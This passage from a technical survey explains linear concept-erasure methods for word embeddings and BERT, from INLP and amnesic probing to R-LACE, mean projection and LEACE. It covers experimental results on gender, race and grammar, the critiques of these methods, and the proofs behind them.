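| Woman 2 | (1, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Man 1 | (−1, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Man 2 | (−1, −4, 1) | (0, −4, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

In round 1, the widest gap is along the first number, so w₁ = (1, 0, 0). The classifier is right about all four people, and P₁ sets the first number to zero. In round 2, the second number still separates woman 2 from man 2, so w₂ = (0, 1, 0). Woman 1 and man 1 are now identical, so the classifier is right about only three people. P₂ sets the second number to zero. Every vector now occurs once in each group, so no classifier can do better than 50%. The third number, which might describe the person's profession, is unchanged.

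The first round was not enough because the widest gap did not lie along the difference between the group averages. The averages were (1, 2, 2) for women and (−1, −2, 2) for men, and after round 1 they still differed in the second number. Linear guardedness requires only equal averages, so a single projection removing the direction (1, 2, 0) would have achieved it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested a single projection of this kind on word vectors and found that it gave about as much linear guarding as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining space less.

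When z is binary, each round removes at most one dimension, and Ravfogel and colleagues bound how much this changes the distance between two vectors. If w has length 1, the distance changes by at most the difference between the vectors' components along w, so two words that lean equally towards one gender stay exactly the same distance apart. The bound does not address whether w also carries other information, and later objections that the method removes more than gender are based on this.

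### Thirty-five rounds on word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues first returned to gender in word embeddings. From the 150,000 most common words in GloVe, they took the 7,500 that leaned most towards "he", the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she" and 7,500 neutral ones. They ran 35 rounds of nullspace projection, using linear SVMs trained to separate the three classes. A linear classifier distinguished the "he" words from the "she" words with 100% accuracy before the projections and 49.3% afterwards.

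Removing ten differences between hand-picked pairs, such as woman − man and mother − father, left a linear classifier with 80.7% accuracy, while ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4%. The number of directions removed therefore does not alone explain INLP's effect. A linear classifier could predict gender from many directions that nobody had thought to list. This also settles the question left open by Gonen and Goldberg's non-linear classifier.

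They then repeated most of the *Lipstick on a Pig* tests. The overlap between automatic clusters and gender, on a scale from 0% to 100%, fell from 100% to 0.31%. Male and female first names no longer differed significantly in their association with career and family words, or with science and art. But the correlation between a profession's original gender leaning and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so the complaint about "nurse" and "receptionist" still largely applies.

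The rest of the embedding seemed intact. For 40 randomly chosen words, the nearest neighbours changed little. First names, however, moved towards famous people and places. The nearest neighbour of "robert" changed from "richard" to "pattinson", and that of "sophia" from "anna" to "hagia". Agreement with human ratings of word similarity even rose, from a correlation of 0.37 to 0.49 on one test. Ravfogel and colleagues had no firm explanation for the rise, but suspected that many word vectors contain a large gender component that people ignore when judging similarity.

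A non-linear classifier, a neural network with one hidden layer, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after the erasure. A non-linear SVM of the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used scored at chance, so testing only with that SVM could have made the erasure look complete.

### Race in tweets

The second experiment used Elazar and Goldberg's race-labelled tweets, with sentiment as y. The encoder was DeepMoji followed by one hidden layer. Ravfogel and colleagues trained this network to predict sentiment, froze it, applied INLP to the hidden layer and retrained only the final linear layer. They varied how strongly race and sentiment were correlated.

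| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy, before | After | TPR gap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 19 points | 16 points |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 29 points | 22 points |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 38 points | 24 points |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 45 points | 15 points |

The gap shrank in every setting, but accuracy fell sharply when the correlation was strong. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a model that can't use race loses a useful clue to sentiment. But in the 80% setting, accuracy ended up 8 points lower than in the balanced setting, where race had been no help. This suggests that the projections also removed information about sentiment.

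Ravfogel and colleagues call the number of rounds somewhat arbitrary and don't state it for these results. In the 80% setting, they found that the first 180 rounds shrank the gap a lot with little harm to accuracy, and that later rounds lowered both the gap and accuracy further. They did not report how well a classifier could still predict race. Han and colleagues' later test on similar tweets suggests that race was still partly predictable.

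### Biographies as a test of erasure

The third experiment used Bias in Bios and helped make the dataset a standard test. De-Arteaga and colleagues had built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that start with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They removed the first sentence of each biography because it states the occupation, which the model must infer from the rest. A typical biography has about 70 words.

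The dataset suits erasure because gender is easy to read from the text and clearly affects predictions. When De-Arteaga and colleagues switched pronouns and titles to the other gender's and removed first names, the predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-list encoder and 12.2% with averaged word vectors. The TPR gap also followed the existing imbalance, as the classifier recognised women better relative to men in occupations with a higher share of women. In a simulation where the people correctly recognised in one round became the candidates for the next, the under-represented gender's share kept shrinking.

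Ravfogel and colleagues used the 393,423 biographies that were still online and left all names and pronouns in. They compared three encoders: word counts, summed word vectors, and BERT, a pretrained language model from Google that they did not fine-tune. The last column gives the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women.

| Encoder | Rounds | Accuracy on profession | Overall TPR gap | Correlation with share of women |
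|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 points | 0.89 → 0.67 |
| Word vectors | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 points | 0.90 → 0.43 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 points | 0.88 → 0.47 |

INLP roughly halved the gap for the two denser encoders but lowered their accuracy by about five points. For word vectors, it also weakened the gap's correlation with existing imbalances more than deleting names and pronouns had. De-Arteaga and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.71 after that deletion.

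In this experiment and the one on tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues changed the algorithm, which affects how to interpret these numbers. The TPR gap compares people within a profession, and gender can remain predictable among nurses even when it is guarded across the whole dataset. So in each round they trained the gender classifier only on people from one randomly chosen profession. This pushes INLP towards hiding gender within each profession, much as Madras and colleagues' adversary for equalized odds did, but differences between professions can still reveal gender.

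They did not report gender accuracy for the biographies either. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) reports it from a new run. With frozen BERT, a linear classifier predicted gender correctly 99.8% of the time before erasure, 99.3% after one round and 52.0% after 50 rounds, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the larger group. Accuracy on profession fell from 79.9% to 71.3%. With BERT first fine-tuned to predict professions, gender accuracy was still 62.8% after 100 rounds.

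The removed directions suggest why running so many rounds has drawbacks. With word vectors, the first direction was about pronouns, with "his" and "he" at one end and "herself" and "she" at the other. Some later directions had recognisable stereotypes such as "cookbooks" or "preschool" at the female end. But the male end of the fifth direction was a list of years such as 1935 and 1955. Ravfogel and colleagues couldn't tell whether such words reflect subtle differences between men's and women's biographies or just noise. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* concludes that the extra rounds are unlikely to remove subtler bias, partly because most of INLP's other effects on word vectors appear only after gender is linearly guarded.

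### What replaced the adversary

INLP still trains classifiers to predict z, as the adversarial methods did, but the encoder is frozen, so it can't change to make gender harder for them to detect. Each classifier is trained on a fixed set of vectors, and once a projection removes a direction, it stays removed. Training each classifier is a convex problem, so there is no need to balance the learning rates of an encoder and an adversary.

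INLP also dropped the reconstruction and prediction losses that kept h informative. It instead limits the change to h with an orthogonal projection, which moves each h to the nearest point in the nullspace. Dropping the losses made it possible to edit word embeddings, which have no single task to supply a prediction loss. The user needs labels for z to fit P but not to apply it, whereas Zemel and colleagues' encoder required each new person's group as an input.

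In the 2022 biography experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues compared INLP with adversarial training. They fine-tuned BERT with a gradient reversal layer until the adversary's accuracy was close to chance. A new classifier could still predict gender from the result with 98.0% accuracy if the adversary had been a neural network, and 99.4% if it had been linear. After INLP, gender accuracy on fine-tuned BERT was 62.8%, so the removal was incomplete but far better than with adversarial training.

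Because INLP needs only vectors and labels, researchers can apply it to data that no encoder produced. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), the vectors are a language model's scores on test items at successive stages of training, and z records whether the prompt was harmful. If the change in scores during training disappeared after the projection, the wording of the prompts might explain it. INLP also remains a common baseline. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) compares removing 20 directions with INLP to removing one with LEACE, and compares each with random projections of the same size.

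This simple method assumes that the classifier applied to h is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues justified the assumption by the structure of neural classifiers. Most consist of an encoder followed by one linear layer, which computes the scores W·h, where W is the layer's weight matrix. They argued that if no linear classifier can predict z from h, this last layer can't take z into account. One can therefore train the network normally, freeze the encoder, insert P just before the last layer and retrain W on the projected vectors.

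The argument is sound only for that position in the network. If P is applied at an earlier layer, the non-linear layers after it may recover z. The argument also overstates the effect of linear guarding on decisions, because picking the highest score is not a linear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues say that INLP isn't designed to ensure statistical parity, and that it assumes new data resemble the data used to fit P.

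The assumption also limits whom the method can protect against. An employer that controls its own last layer can keep it linear, but the untrusted vendor in the 2013 setting could train a neural network on h. On the word vectors, a network with one hidden layer recovered gender 85% of the time.

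## Erasure as a way to measure what a model uses, 2020–2022

Within months of publishing nullspace projection, some of its inventors were using it to erase harmless concepts, such as part of speech, and so find out whether a language model relies on them. This use involved no sensitive attribute and no untrusted vendor.

A probe shows only that a property z can be read from a representation h, not that the model uses z. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. It proposes erasing the property and checking how the model's predictions change. If they get worse, the model was probably using the property.

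### Erasing grammar from BERT

BERT computes a vector of 768 numbers for each word in a sentence, and its last layer turns this vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. In amnesic probing, h is the vector, y is the word itself and z is a grammatical property of the word. The method has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict z from h. If it can't beat the majority guess, there is nothing to test.
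2. Run INLP until a linear probe is within one point of the majority guess.
3. Feed the edited h into BERT's unchanged last layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.
4. Remove the same number of randomly chosen directions from the original h and measure again.
5. Attach the true value of z to the edited h, retrain the last layer, and see whether accuracy returns.

Step 4 removes random directions as a control. Any projection destroys some information, so a drop in accuracy counts as evidence only if it is larger than the drop from random removal. Step 5 checks whether INLP removed other information along with z. If it did, restoring z alone should not recover the lost accuracy.

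In the first experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right 94% of the time before any erasure.

| Property (number of values) | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (majority guess) | Word accuracy, z erased | Random directions removed | z restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (41) | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech (45) | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
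| Coarse part of speech (12) | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity (19) | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase (2) | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase (2) | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest result. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by fewer than 5. Restoring it brought accuracy above the starting level, because the true label is extra information. Attaching that label to an unedited representation h also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery means reaching about 97% or 98%. By that measure, accuracy did not fully recover when fine part of speech was restored.

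By contrast, a probe reads phrase boundaries easily, yet erasing them did not reduce BERT's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was 0.09, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that a successful probe does not imply that later parts of the network use the information. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but phrase boundaries alone show that a property can be easy to read even when erasing it has no measurable effect.

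BERT's training task hides the word, which makes prediction harder. Accuracy in that setting was 57.0%. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered it to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after. Random removal did not change accuracy on determiners, so the erasure seems to have removed a particular distinction rather than caused general damage.

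Results from earlier layers are harder to interpret. When the word was left unmasked in BERT's input, erasing coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, so the later layers had rebuilt most of what was erased. The layers where the property mattered most also differed from those where probes could predict it. When the word was masked, erasure did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, while probes predicted part of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

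### When the random-direction control fails

The drops in the table are in exactly the same order as the number of directions removed, from grammatical role at the top to phrase ends at the bottom. Elazar and colleagues therefore declined to rank the properties by importance. The control is meant to separate the effect of removing z from the effect of the number of directions removed, but it becomes uninformative when that number is very small or very large.

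Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves almost nothing of the vector, whichever directions they are. With the word hidden, INLP collected 820 directions for grammatical role, more than the vector's 768 dimensions, and accuracy was 4.7% after both targeted and random removal. The comparison between targeted and random removal is also unstable when so many directions are removed. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the INLP experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of three properties.

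At the other extreme, removing a few directions from a large vector may change nothing even when the property is essential. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, using a task with known answers. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single noun phrase. For example, "some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" does not imply "no animals bark". The answer depends only on whether the new phrase is more general, more specific or unrelated, and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of the inference.

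Rozanova and colleagues erased both concepts from a model that was right 79.8% of the time, and its accuracy rose by 0.3 points. When they erased the answer itself, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting the answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. A second model lost 16.5 points. The first model's vector must still have contained the answer, because the model's own classifier still usually got it right from that vector. The researchers suspect that large vectors store information redundantly. This undermines the inference that a model doesn't use a concept if erasing it has no effect, including for phrase boundaries in BERT, where INLP removed only 22 and 36 directions.

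They proposed the reverse operation, "mnestic" probing, which keeps only the directions the probes found and deletes the rest. As they added these directions back, accuracy rose quickly and steadily for the answer and for the relation between the two phrases, but for the type of context it rose hardly faster than with random directions. A single random draw is a poor baseline because the results varied a great deal between draws. As few as three random directions could match the full vector or do far worse.

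### A second BERT that has forgotten the concept

Concepts in text tend to occur together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one. For example, a commentator's choice of adjectives depends on which politician the article is about. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) aimed to measure how much a classifier's output depends on one concept when everything else stays the same. The ideal test would rewrite each text without the concept, but they considered this too difficult to automate, so they instead trained a second copy of BERT to remove the concept from its representations.

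They continued BERT's pretraining with the loss

L = L_words + L_sentences + L_control − λ·L_z

The first two terms are BERT's usual objectives, predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. L_control is the error in predicting a related concept that h should keep, such as race when z is gender. L_z is the adversary's error in predicting z, and its minus sign comes from a gradient reversal layer. One classifier was then trained on the original h and another on the new h. The estimated effect of z is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classifiers' predicted probabilities, averaged over the test texts.

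Feder and colleagues' work stands out because they could check their estimates. They generated 33,738 sentences about people's moods from templates and paired each with two copies, one changing only the person's gender and the other only their race. The difference in a classifier's output between a sentence and its copy is the true effect of the changed attribute. They used a balanced dataset, in which mood was unrelated to gender and race, and a skewed one, in which it was correlated with them.

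| Concept | Training data | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Skewed | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Skewed | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

INLP overestimated every effect, and its estimate for race in the balanced data was about 40 times too high. Feder and colleagues suggest that this is because INLP does not protect the control concepts. They ran it with default settings and without a random-direction control, so a careful user might have noticed the problem. Still, the results show how much of an apparent effect can come from unintended damage to other information.

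CausaLM came much closer, although it too overestimated the smallest effect threefold. It requires the researcher to decide in advance which related concepts to protect, and to have labels for them. It also compares two classifiers trained on different encoders, which is not quite the same as examining one finished model. Elazar and colleagues had rejected adversarial training for amnesic probing because it changes the model under study and leaves information behind.

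### Pushing h across the boundary

Researchers who erase z from a model can predict only that the model will get worse, which would also happen if the erasure damaged the model in other ways. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) sought a more specific prediction by changing the value of z instead of erasing it.

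Their test sentences were like "The skater the officers love ___ happy", where BERT has to choose between "is" and "are". The verb should agree with "the skater", because the gap is outside the relative clause "the officers love". If BERT wrongly treated the gap as inside the clause, it should prefer "are", to agree with "the officers". Here z is whether a word is inside a relative clause, and changing z should produce a specific grammatical error.

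They ran INLP to find eight directions, w₁ to w₈, that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside. Let h_N be the part of h that survives the projection. If each wᵢ has length 1 and points towards "inside", the two edited vectors are

h_in = h_N + α Σᵢ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h_out = h_N − α Σᵢ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

Suppose h = (−0.5, 2) and the only direction is w = (1, 0). The component of h along w is negative, so the word is outside a clause. Erasure would give (0, 2). With α = 4, the value in the paper's main experiments, h_in is (2, 2) and h_out is (−2, 2). The method, called AlterRep, moves every word firmly to the chosen side of each boundary.

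In BERT's middle layers, pushing the gap "inside" raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 points. Pushing it "outside" lowered that probability by at most 2 points, from a starting point of only 8%, but by up to 16 points in sentences that BERT had originally got wrong. These improvements are hard to explain if the edits simply damaged the model. The edits also did not matter where no effect was expected, such as when both nouns were singular, and ten random subspaces did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly.

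In every layer, probes could accurately tell whether a word was inside or outside a relative clause, but only edits to the middle layers affected the model's verb predictions in the expected way. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that an edit without the expected effect is weaker evidence than a successful one, because later non-linear layers may transform the edited vector in ways a linear method can't anticipate.

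### Probes that learn the wrong features

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) challenged an assumption behind all the INLP experiments, that a classifier trained to predict z finds the directions that represent z. Researchers already knew that a probe will use a correlated feature if that makes it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that a probe may use such a feature even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

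Their proof concerns support vector machines and other classifiers that maximise the margin, or gap, between the groups. Here is an invented case in which the first number in h encodes profession (positive for surgeons) and the second encodes gender (positive for women):

| Person | h | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman, nurse | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
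| Man, nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Man, surgeon | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe could predict gender perfectly from the second number alone. The people nearest its boundary would be the female surgeon and the male nurse, each at a distance of 1. For these two, profession also predicts gender, so tilting the boundary moves them further from it. The other two start further away, so they can move closer. A support vector machine learns the probe with weights (1, 1), which puts all four people 1.41 from the boundary.

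INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which is half profession. The female surgeon and the male nurse become identical, so their professions can no longer be told apart, while the second number still reveals the gender of the other two. Before the removal, a profession classifier that used only the first number was fair and scored both surgeons 1. It now scores the male surgeon 2 and the female surgeon 0. A second round removes the one remaining direction and sets every vector to zero.

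To test this on real models, Kumar and colleagues trained "clean" classifiers on examples that all had the same value of z, so z could not help the classifiers predict y. Removing z should therefore not change their predictions. The tasks were judging whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as z; predicting the sentiment of tweets, with race as z; predicting whether a tweet mentions a user, with gender as z; and an artificial task. The researchers varied how often y and z agreed in the data used for INLP.

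INLP still eventually reduced the clean classifier to random guessing on the contradiction task whenever y and z were correlated at all, and accuracy fell below 60% on both tweet tasks. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On the artificial task, when y and z agreed 80% of the time, changing z in the input moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points at the moment accuracy began to drop, more than before INLP started. Adversarial training could also make a clean classifier start using z.

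Kumar and colleagues concluded that amnesic probing would wrongly report that these classifiers relied on z. Their account of the method treats any drop in accuracy as evidence and leaves out its two controls. The random-direction control probably wouldn't have helped much, because it detects damage from removing too many directions, and the damage here comes from removing particular useful ones. Restoring z is a better safeguard, since a model can't use the true gender to work out which of two identical vectors belonged to the surgeon. But if gender and profession are strongly correlated, restoring gender would bring back much of the accuracy and hide the damage.

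The proof supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. It requires the margin condition, and in the invented example the two groups' averages differ only in the second number, so an eraser based on averages would have left profession intact. Such an eraser would not leave profession intact when profession and gender are correlated across the whole dataset, because the averages then differ in profession as well.

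### Nothing leaks, and nothing else changes

Replacing every h with zeros would protect applicants' gender, but it would also remove the information an employer needs. If a researcher used the same eraser to measure what a model uses, every concept would look essential. An employer can also retrain the last layer after erasure and accept some loss of accuracy, whereas a researcher studying how an existing model works has to leave the rest of the model unchanged. Elazar and colleagues called the two requirements for erasure completeness, meaning that z is gone, and selectivity, meaning that the rest of h is intact.

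Elazar and Goldberg had counted any leak as a failure, whereas Kumar and colleagues propose to measure whether the classifier uses z. Their spuriousness score compares the classifier's accuracy with that of a clean classifier on examples where the usual correlation between y and z doesn't hold. If the clean classifier gets 80% of these right and the classifier under test gets 60%, the score is 1 − 60/80, or 0.25.

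Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, responded to the broader criticism by measuring completeness and selectivity directly. They used sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The concept z was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to leave alone was the number of the nearer noun ("keys"). They trained a separate probe for each property, on data where the two were independent, and applied the probes to BERT's edited vectors. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, on a scale from 0 to 1. AlterRep, using the same classifiers, scored 1.00 and 0.72. They concluded that the most serious objections apply to removing a concept and much less to changing its value.

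INLP scores low here because it leaves information about z behind, not because it causes the damage that worried Kumar and colleagues, but this test measures selectivity on only one other property. The completeness score may also be unfair to erasure. It requires a probe to be maximally uncertain about a vector with no grammatical number, and the probes never saw such vectors in training. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that every English subject is singular or plural, so no real sentence corresponds to the erased vector.

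In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues looked for the linear edit that moves h the least among those that achieve linear guardedness.

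## Closed-form linear erasure, 2022–2023

In each round, INLP removes the direction used by its latest classifier. These directions are not guaranteed to be the best ones to remove, and every extra round risks more damage to the rest of h. In 2022 and 2023, several groups looked for the smallest linear edit that removes z completely. Their first methods used numerical optimisation, and later work produced a formula that needs no training.

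### A min-max game with a projection

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues returned to the adversarial contest of 2015, but made both sides linear. The encoder stays frozen. An eraser applies an orthogonal projection P that removes exactly K directions from h, and an adversary with weights w predicts z from what remains:

max over P, min over w, of Σ_n loss(z_n, w·Ph_n)

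The adversary minimizes its loss, and P should maximize that minimum. Since K is fixed in advance, the eraser can't discard most of h, so the game needs no reconstruction term.

P has to be chosen first, and the adversary then chooses w in response. If w were chosen first, removing its single direction would be enough to defeat the adversary, even if many other directions still revealed z. An early version of the paper reversed the order, in the mistaken belief that the order made no difference. David Schneider-Joseph, later one of the inventors of LEACE, pointed out the error.

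If the adversary is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution with K = 1. The best P removes the direction of the covariance between h and z, which for two groups is the direction of the difference between their average vectors. INLP with the same loss instead removes the direction of the regression weights. The two directions differ when the entries of h are correlated, so INLP may need more rounds.

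For logistic regression there is no such formula, and games of this kind are NP-hard in general. One obstacle is that mixtures of projections are usually not projections. If one projection keeps only the first of two numbers and another keeps only the second, their average halves both numbers. R-LACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, allows these mixtures during the search. They form a set called the Fantope, which contains the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of directions kept. An eigenvalue of 1 keeps a direction, 0 removes it and 0.5 halves it. The algorithm repeats three steps:

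1. Hold P fixed and change w slightly to lower the loss.
2. Hold w fixed and change P slightly to raise the loss.
3. Move P back to the nearest point in the Fantope, by subtracting the same constant from all its eigenvalues and cutting them off at 0 and 1. The constant is chosen so that the eigenvalues have the right sum.

At the end, R-LACE rounds P to a true projection by keeping the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

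The relaxation makes the set of allowed matrices convex, but the alternating steps are still not guaranteed to converge. On word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 50,000 steps. Every 1,000 steps, they froze P, trained a classifier to convergence and recorded its loss, so Elazar and Goldberg's fresh-attacker test became part of training. They kept the P with the highest loss.

Removing a single direction from GloVe vectors brought a linear classifier's accuracy on gender close to chance, while INLP had not reached that level after removing 20. Results were similar for frozen BERT representations of the biographies, where always guessing the larger gender group gives 53.5% accuracy.

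| Eraser | Directions removed | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.8% | 79.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.2% | 79.2% |
| R-LACE | 50 | 53.2% | 76.7% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.3% | 79.6% |
| INLP | 50 | 52.0% | 71.3% |

In BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, removing one direction with R-LACE reduced gender-prediction accuracy to 53.6%, compared with 62.8% after 100 rounds of INLP.

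Ravfogel and colleagues found this surprising, because INLP had shown that many directions predict gender. But the average vectors of two groups differ along a single line. Many directions predict z because every direction that isn't at right angles to this line shows some of the difference, and removing the line removes the difference from all of them.

They also applied R-LACE directly to the pixels of small greyscale photographs of faces. Removing one direction was again enough to prevent a linear classifier from detecting glasses, a smile or a beard. For sunglasses, however, the edit superimposed sunglasses on the faces. Guarding z requires only that the classifier can't distinguish faces that originally had sunglasses from those that didn't, and adding sunglasses to every face also meets this requirement.

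### Removing covariances and averages directly

A direction defined by covariance can be computed directly, without a game. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, compute the matrix of covariances between the numbers in h and the numbers that encode z. They then use singular value decomposition to rank directions in h by how strongly they covary with z. Most uses of this technique keep the top directions, but spectral attribute removal (SAL) removes the top k and keeps the rest. On the BERT biographies, finding the projection took 0.35 seconds, against 35 minutes for INLP. Accuracy on profession fell from 80% to 78% with SAL and to 69% with INLP. SAL also worked with few labels. In an experiment on tweets, with 100,000 examples for training the sentiment classifier but only 5,000 with labels for race, sentiment accuracy fell by at most one point with SAL, while INLP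 reduced it to between 57% and 59%.

In their experiment on word vectors, removing the first direction had no effect on a linear classifier's accuracy, which fell to 50.2% only after they removed a second. This looks odd, because one direction should be enough for two groups. The method assumes that the vectors average zero. These probably did not, so the first direction would mostly have captured what all the words had in common.

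Mean projection, the method in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, is simpler still. It subtracts one group's average vector from the other's and projects out the difference. For n groups it needs n − 1 projections. Among the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, mean projection changed 8 and INLP changed 43. In 2020, INLP had unexpectedly raised agreement with human ratings of word similarity from 0.37 to 0.49. The comparison showed that this improvement came from reducing the number of dimensions, not from removing gender. A mean projection alone raised agreement only to 0.385, but 34 further projections along random directions brought it to about 0.48.

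Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, as the six people in the first section show. Both groups average zero, so the method has nothing left to remove, but a crude rule still classifies four of the six correctly. The paper judges guarding by the number of mistakes, in line with the 2020 definition by Ravfogel and colleagues, and by that measure z is still not guarded. It therefore also proposes a projection based on the Tukey median, a central point that a few outliers can't move far. This version guarantees close to the largest number of mistakes possible in the worst case, but finding the median in hundreds of dimensions takes so much computation that the experiments used only the mean.

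Fair PCA came from the fairness literature. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the dimension of vectors by projecting them onto the few directions that preserve most of their variation. In *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) wanted the projected vectors to be independent of z, which a linear projection can't always achieve. They therefore required only that linear functions of the projected vectors have zero covariance with z, and showed that this amounts to giving both groups the same average. Their method projects out the difference between the group averages and runs ordinary PCA on the rest. If PCA doesn't reduce the dimension further, the result is the same as SAL's.

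Kleindessner and colleagues also point out that equal averages are enough for full independence when both groups are normally distributed with the same covariances, because such groups can differ only in their averages. For other cases, they offer a variant that also approximately equalises the covariances.

The new method's main advantage over earlier versions of fair PCA was speed. One earlier version needed more than 2,000 seconds on artificial data with 100 numbers per vector. With 800 numbers per vector, the new method took less than half a second, while INLP took about 1,270 seconds and R-LACE about 260, even though Kleindessner and colleagues had cut R-LACE's maximum number of iterations from 75,000 to 10,000.

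### Three equivalent conditions

SAL, mean projection and fair PCA all worked well against linear classifiers, but their inventors had not proved that they stop every linear classifier. *LEACE*, named after least-squares concept erasure, contains the proof. Write z as a list with one number per group, which is 1 for the person's own group and 0 for the others. The following conditions are then equivalent:

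- Every group has the same average h.
- Every number in h has zero covariance with every number in z.
- h linearly guards z, which means that for every convex loss, no linear predictor of z has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction.

The third condition extends the first section's definition by Ravfogel and colleagues, which uses only log-loss. Under log-loss, the condition means that a linear classifier can extract exactly zero information about z.

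**Equal averages and zero covariance.** Let p_j be the share of people in group j. Because z_j is zero for everyone outside the group,

Cov(h_i, z_j) = mean of h_i z_j − p_j · (mean of h_i) = p_j · (mean of h_i in group j − mean of h_i)

No group is empty, so p_j is positive. The covariance is therefore zero exactly when group j has the same average as everyone together.

**Equal averages imply guarding.** A linear predictor gives each person a list of scores, Θh + b. A group's average score is Θ times its average h, plus b, so if every group has the same average h, call it m, every group has the average score Θm + b. By Jensen's inequality, when the loss is convex, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. The predictor's loss is therefore at least as high as the loss from ignoring h and predicting Θm + b for everybody.

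**Guarding implies equal averages.** It is enough to consider log-loss. The best constant prediction gives everyone the probabilities p_j. Start from this prediction, with Θ = 0, and ask whether a small change in Θ would help. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the weights for group j is

mean of (p_j − z_j)h = p_j · (mean of h − mean of h in group j)

If h guards z, no change can lower the loss, so the derivative of the loss is zero and the average of h in group j equals the overall average. The same argument applies to every group.

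### The condition on the eraser

Consider an eraser of the form r(h) = Ph + c, where P is a matrix and c a constant vector. Let Σ_hz be the matrix of covariances between h and z. Covariance is linear and a constant doesn't affect it, so

Cov(r(h), z) = PΣ_hz

By the theorem, the edited vector linearly guards z exactly when PΣ_hz = 0. For two groups, every column of Σ_hz is a multiple of δ, the difference between the group averages, so the condition reduces to Pδ = 0. For k groups, there are at most k − 1 directions to remove. Mean projection and fair PCA satisfy the condition, as does SAL if it removes all of these directions.

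The condition leaves a great deal of freedom, since setting P to zero and deleting everything also satisfies it. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the r that minimises the mean of ‖r(h) − h‖². The answer is

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − m)

where m is the overall average of h. The formula describes three steps:

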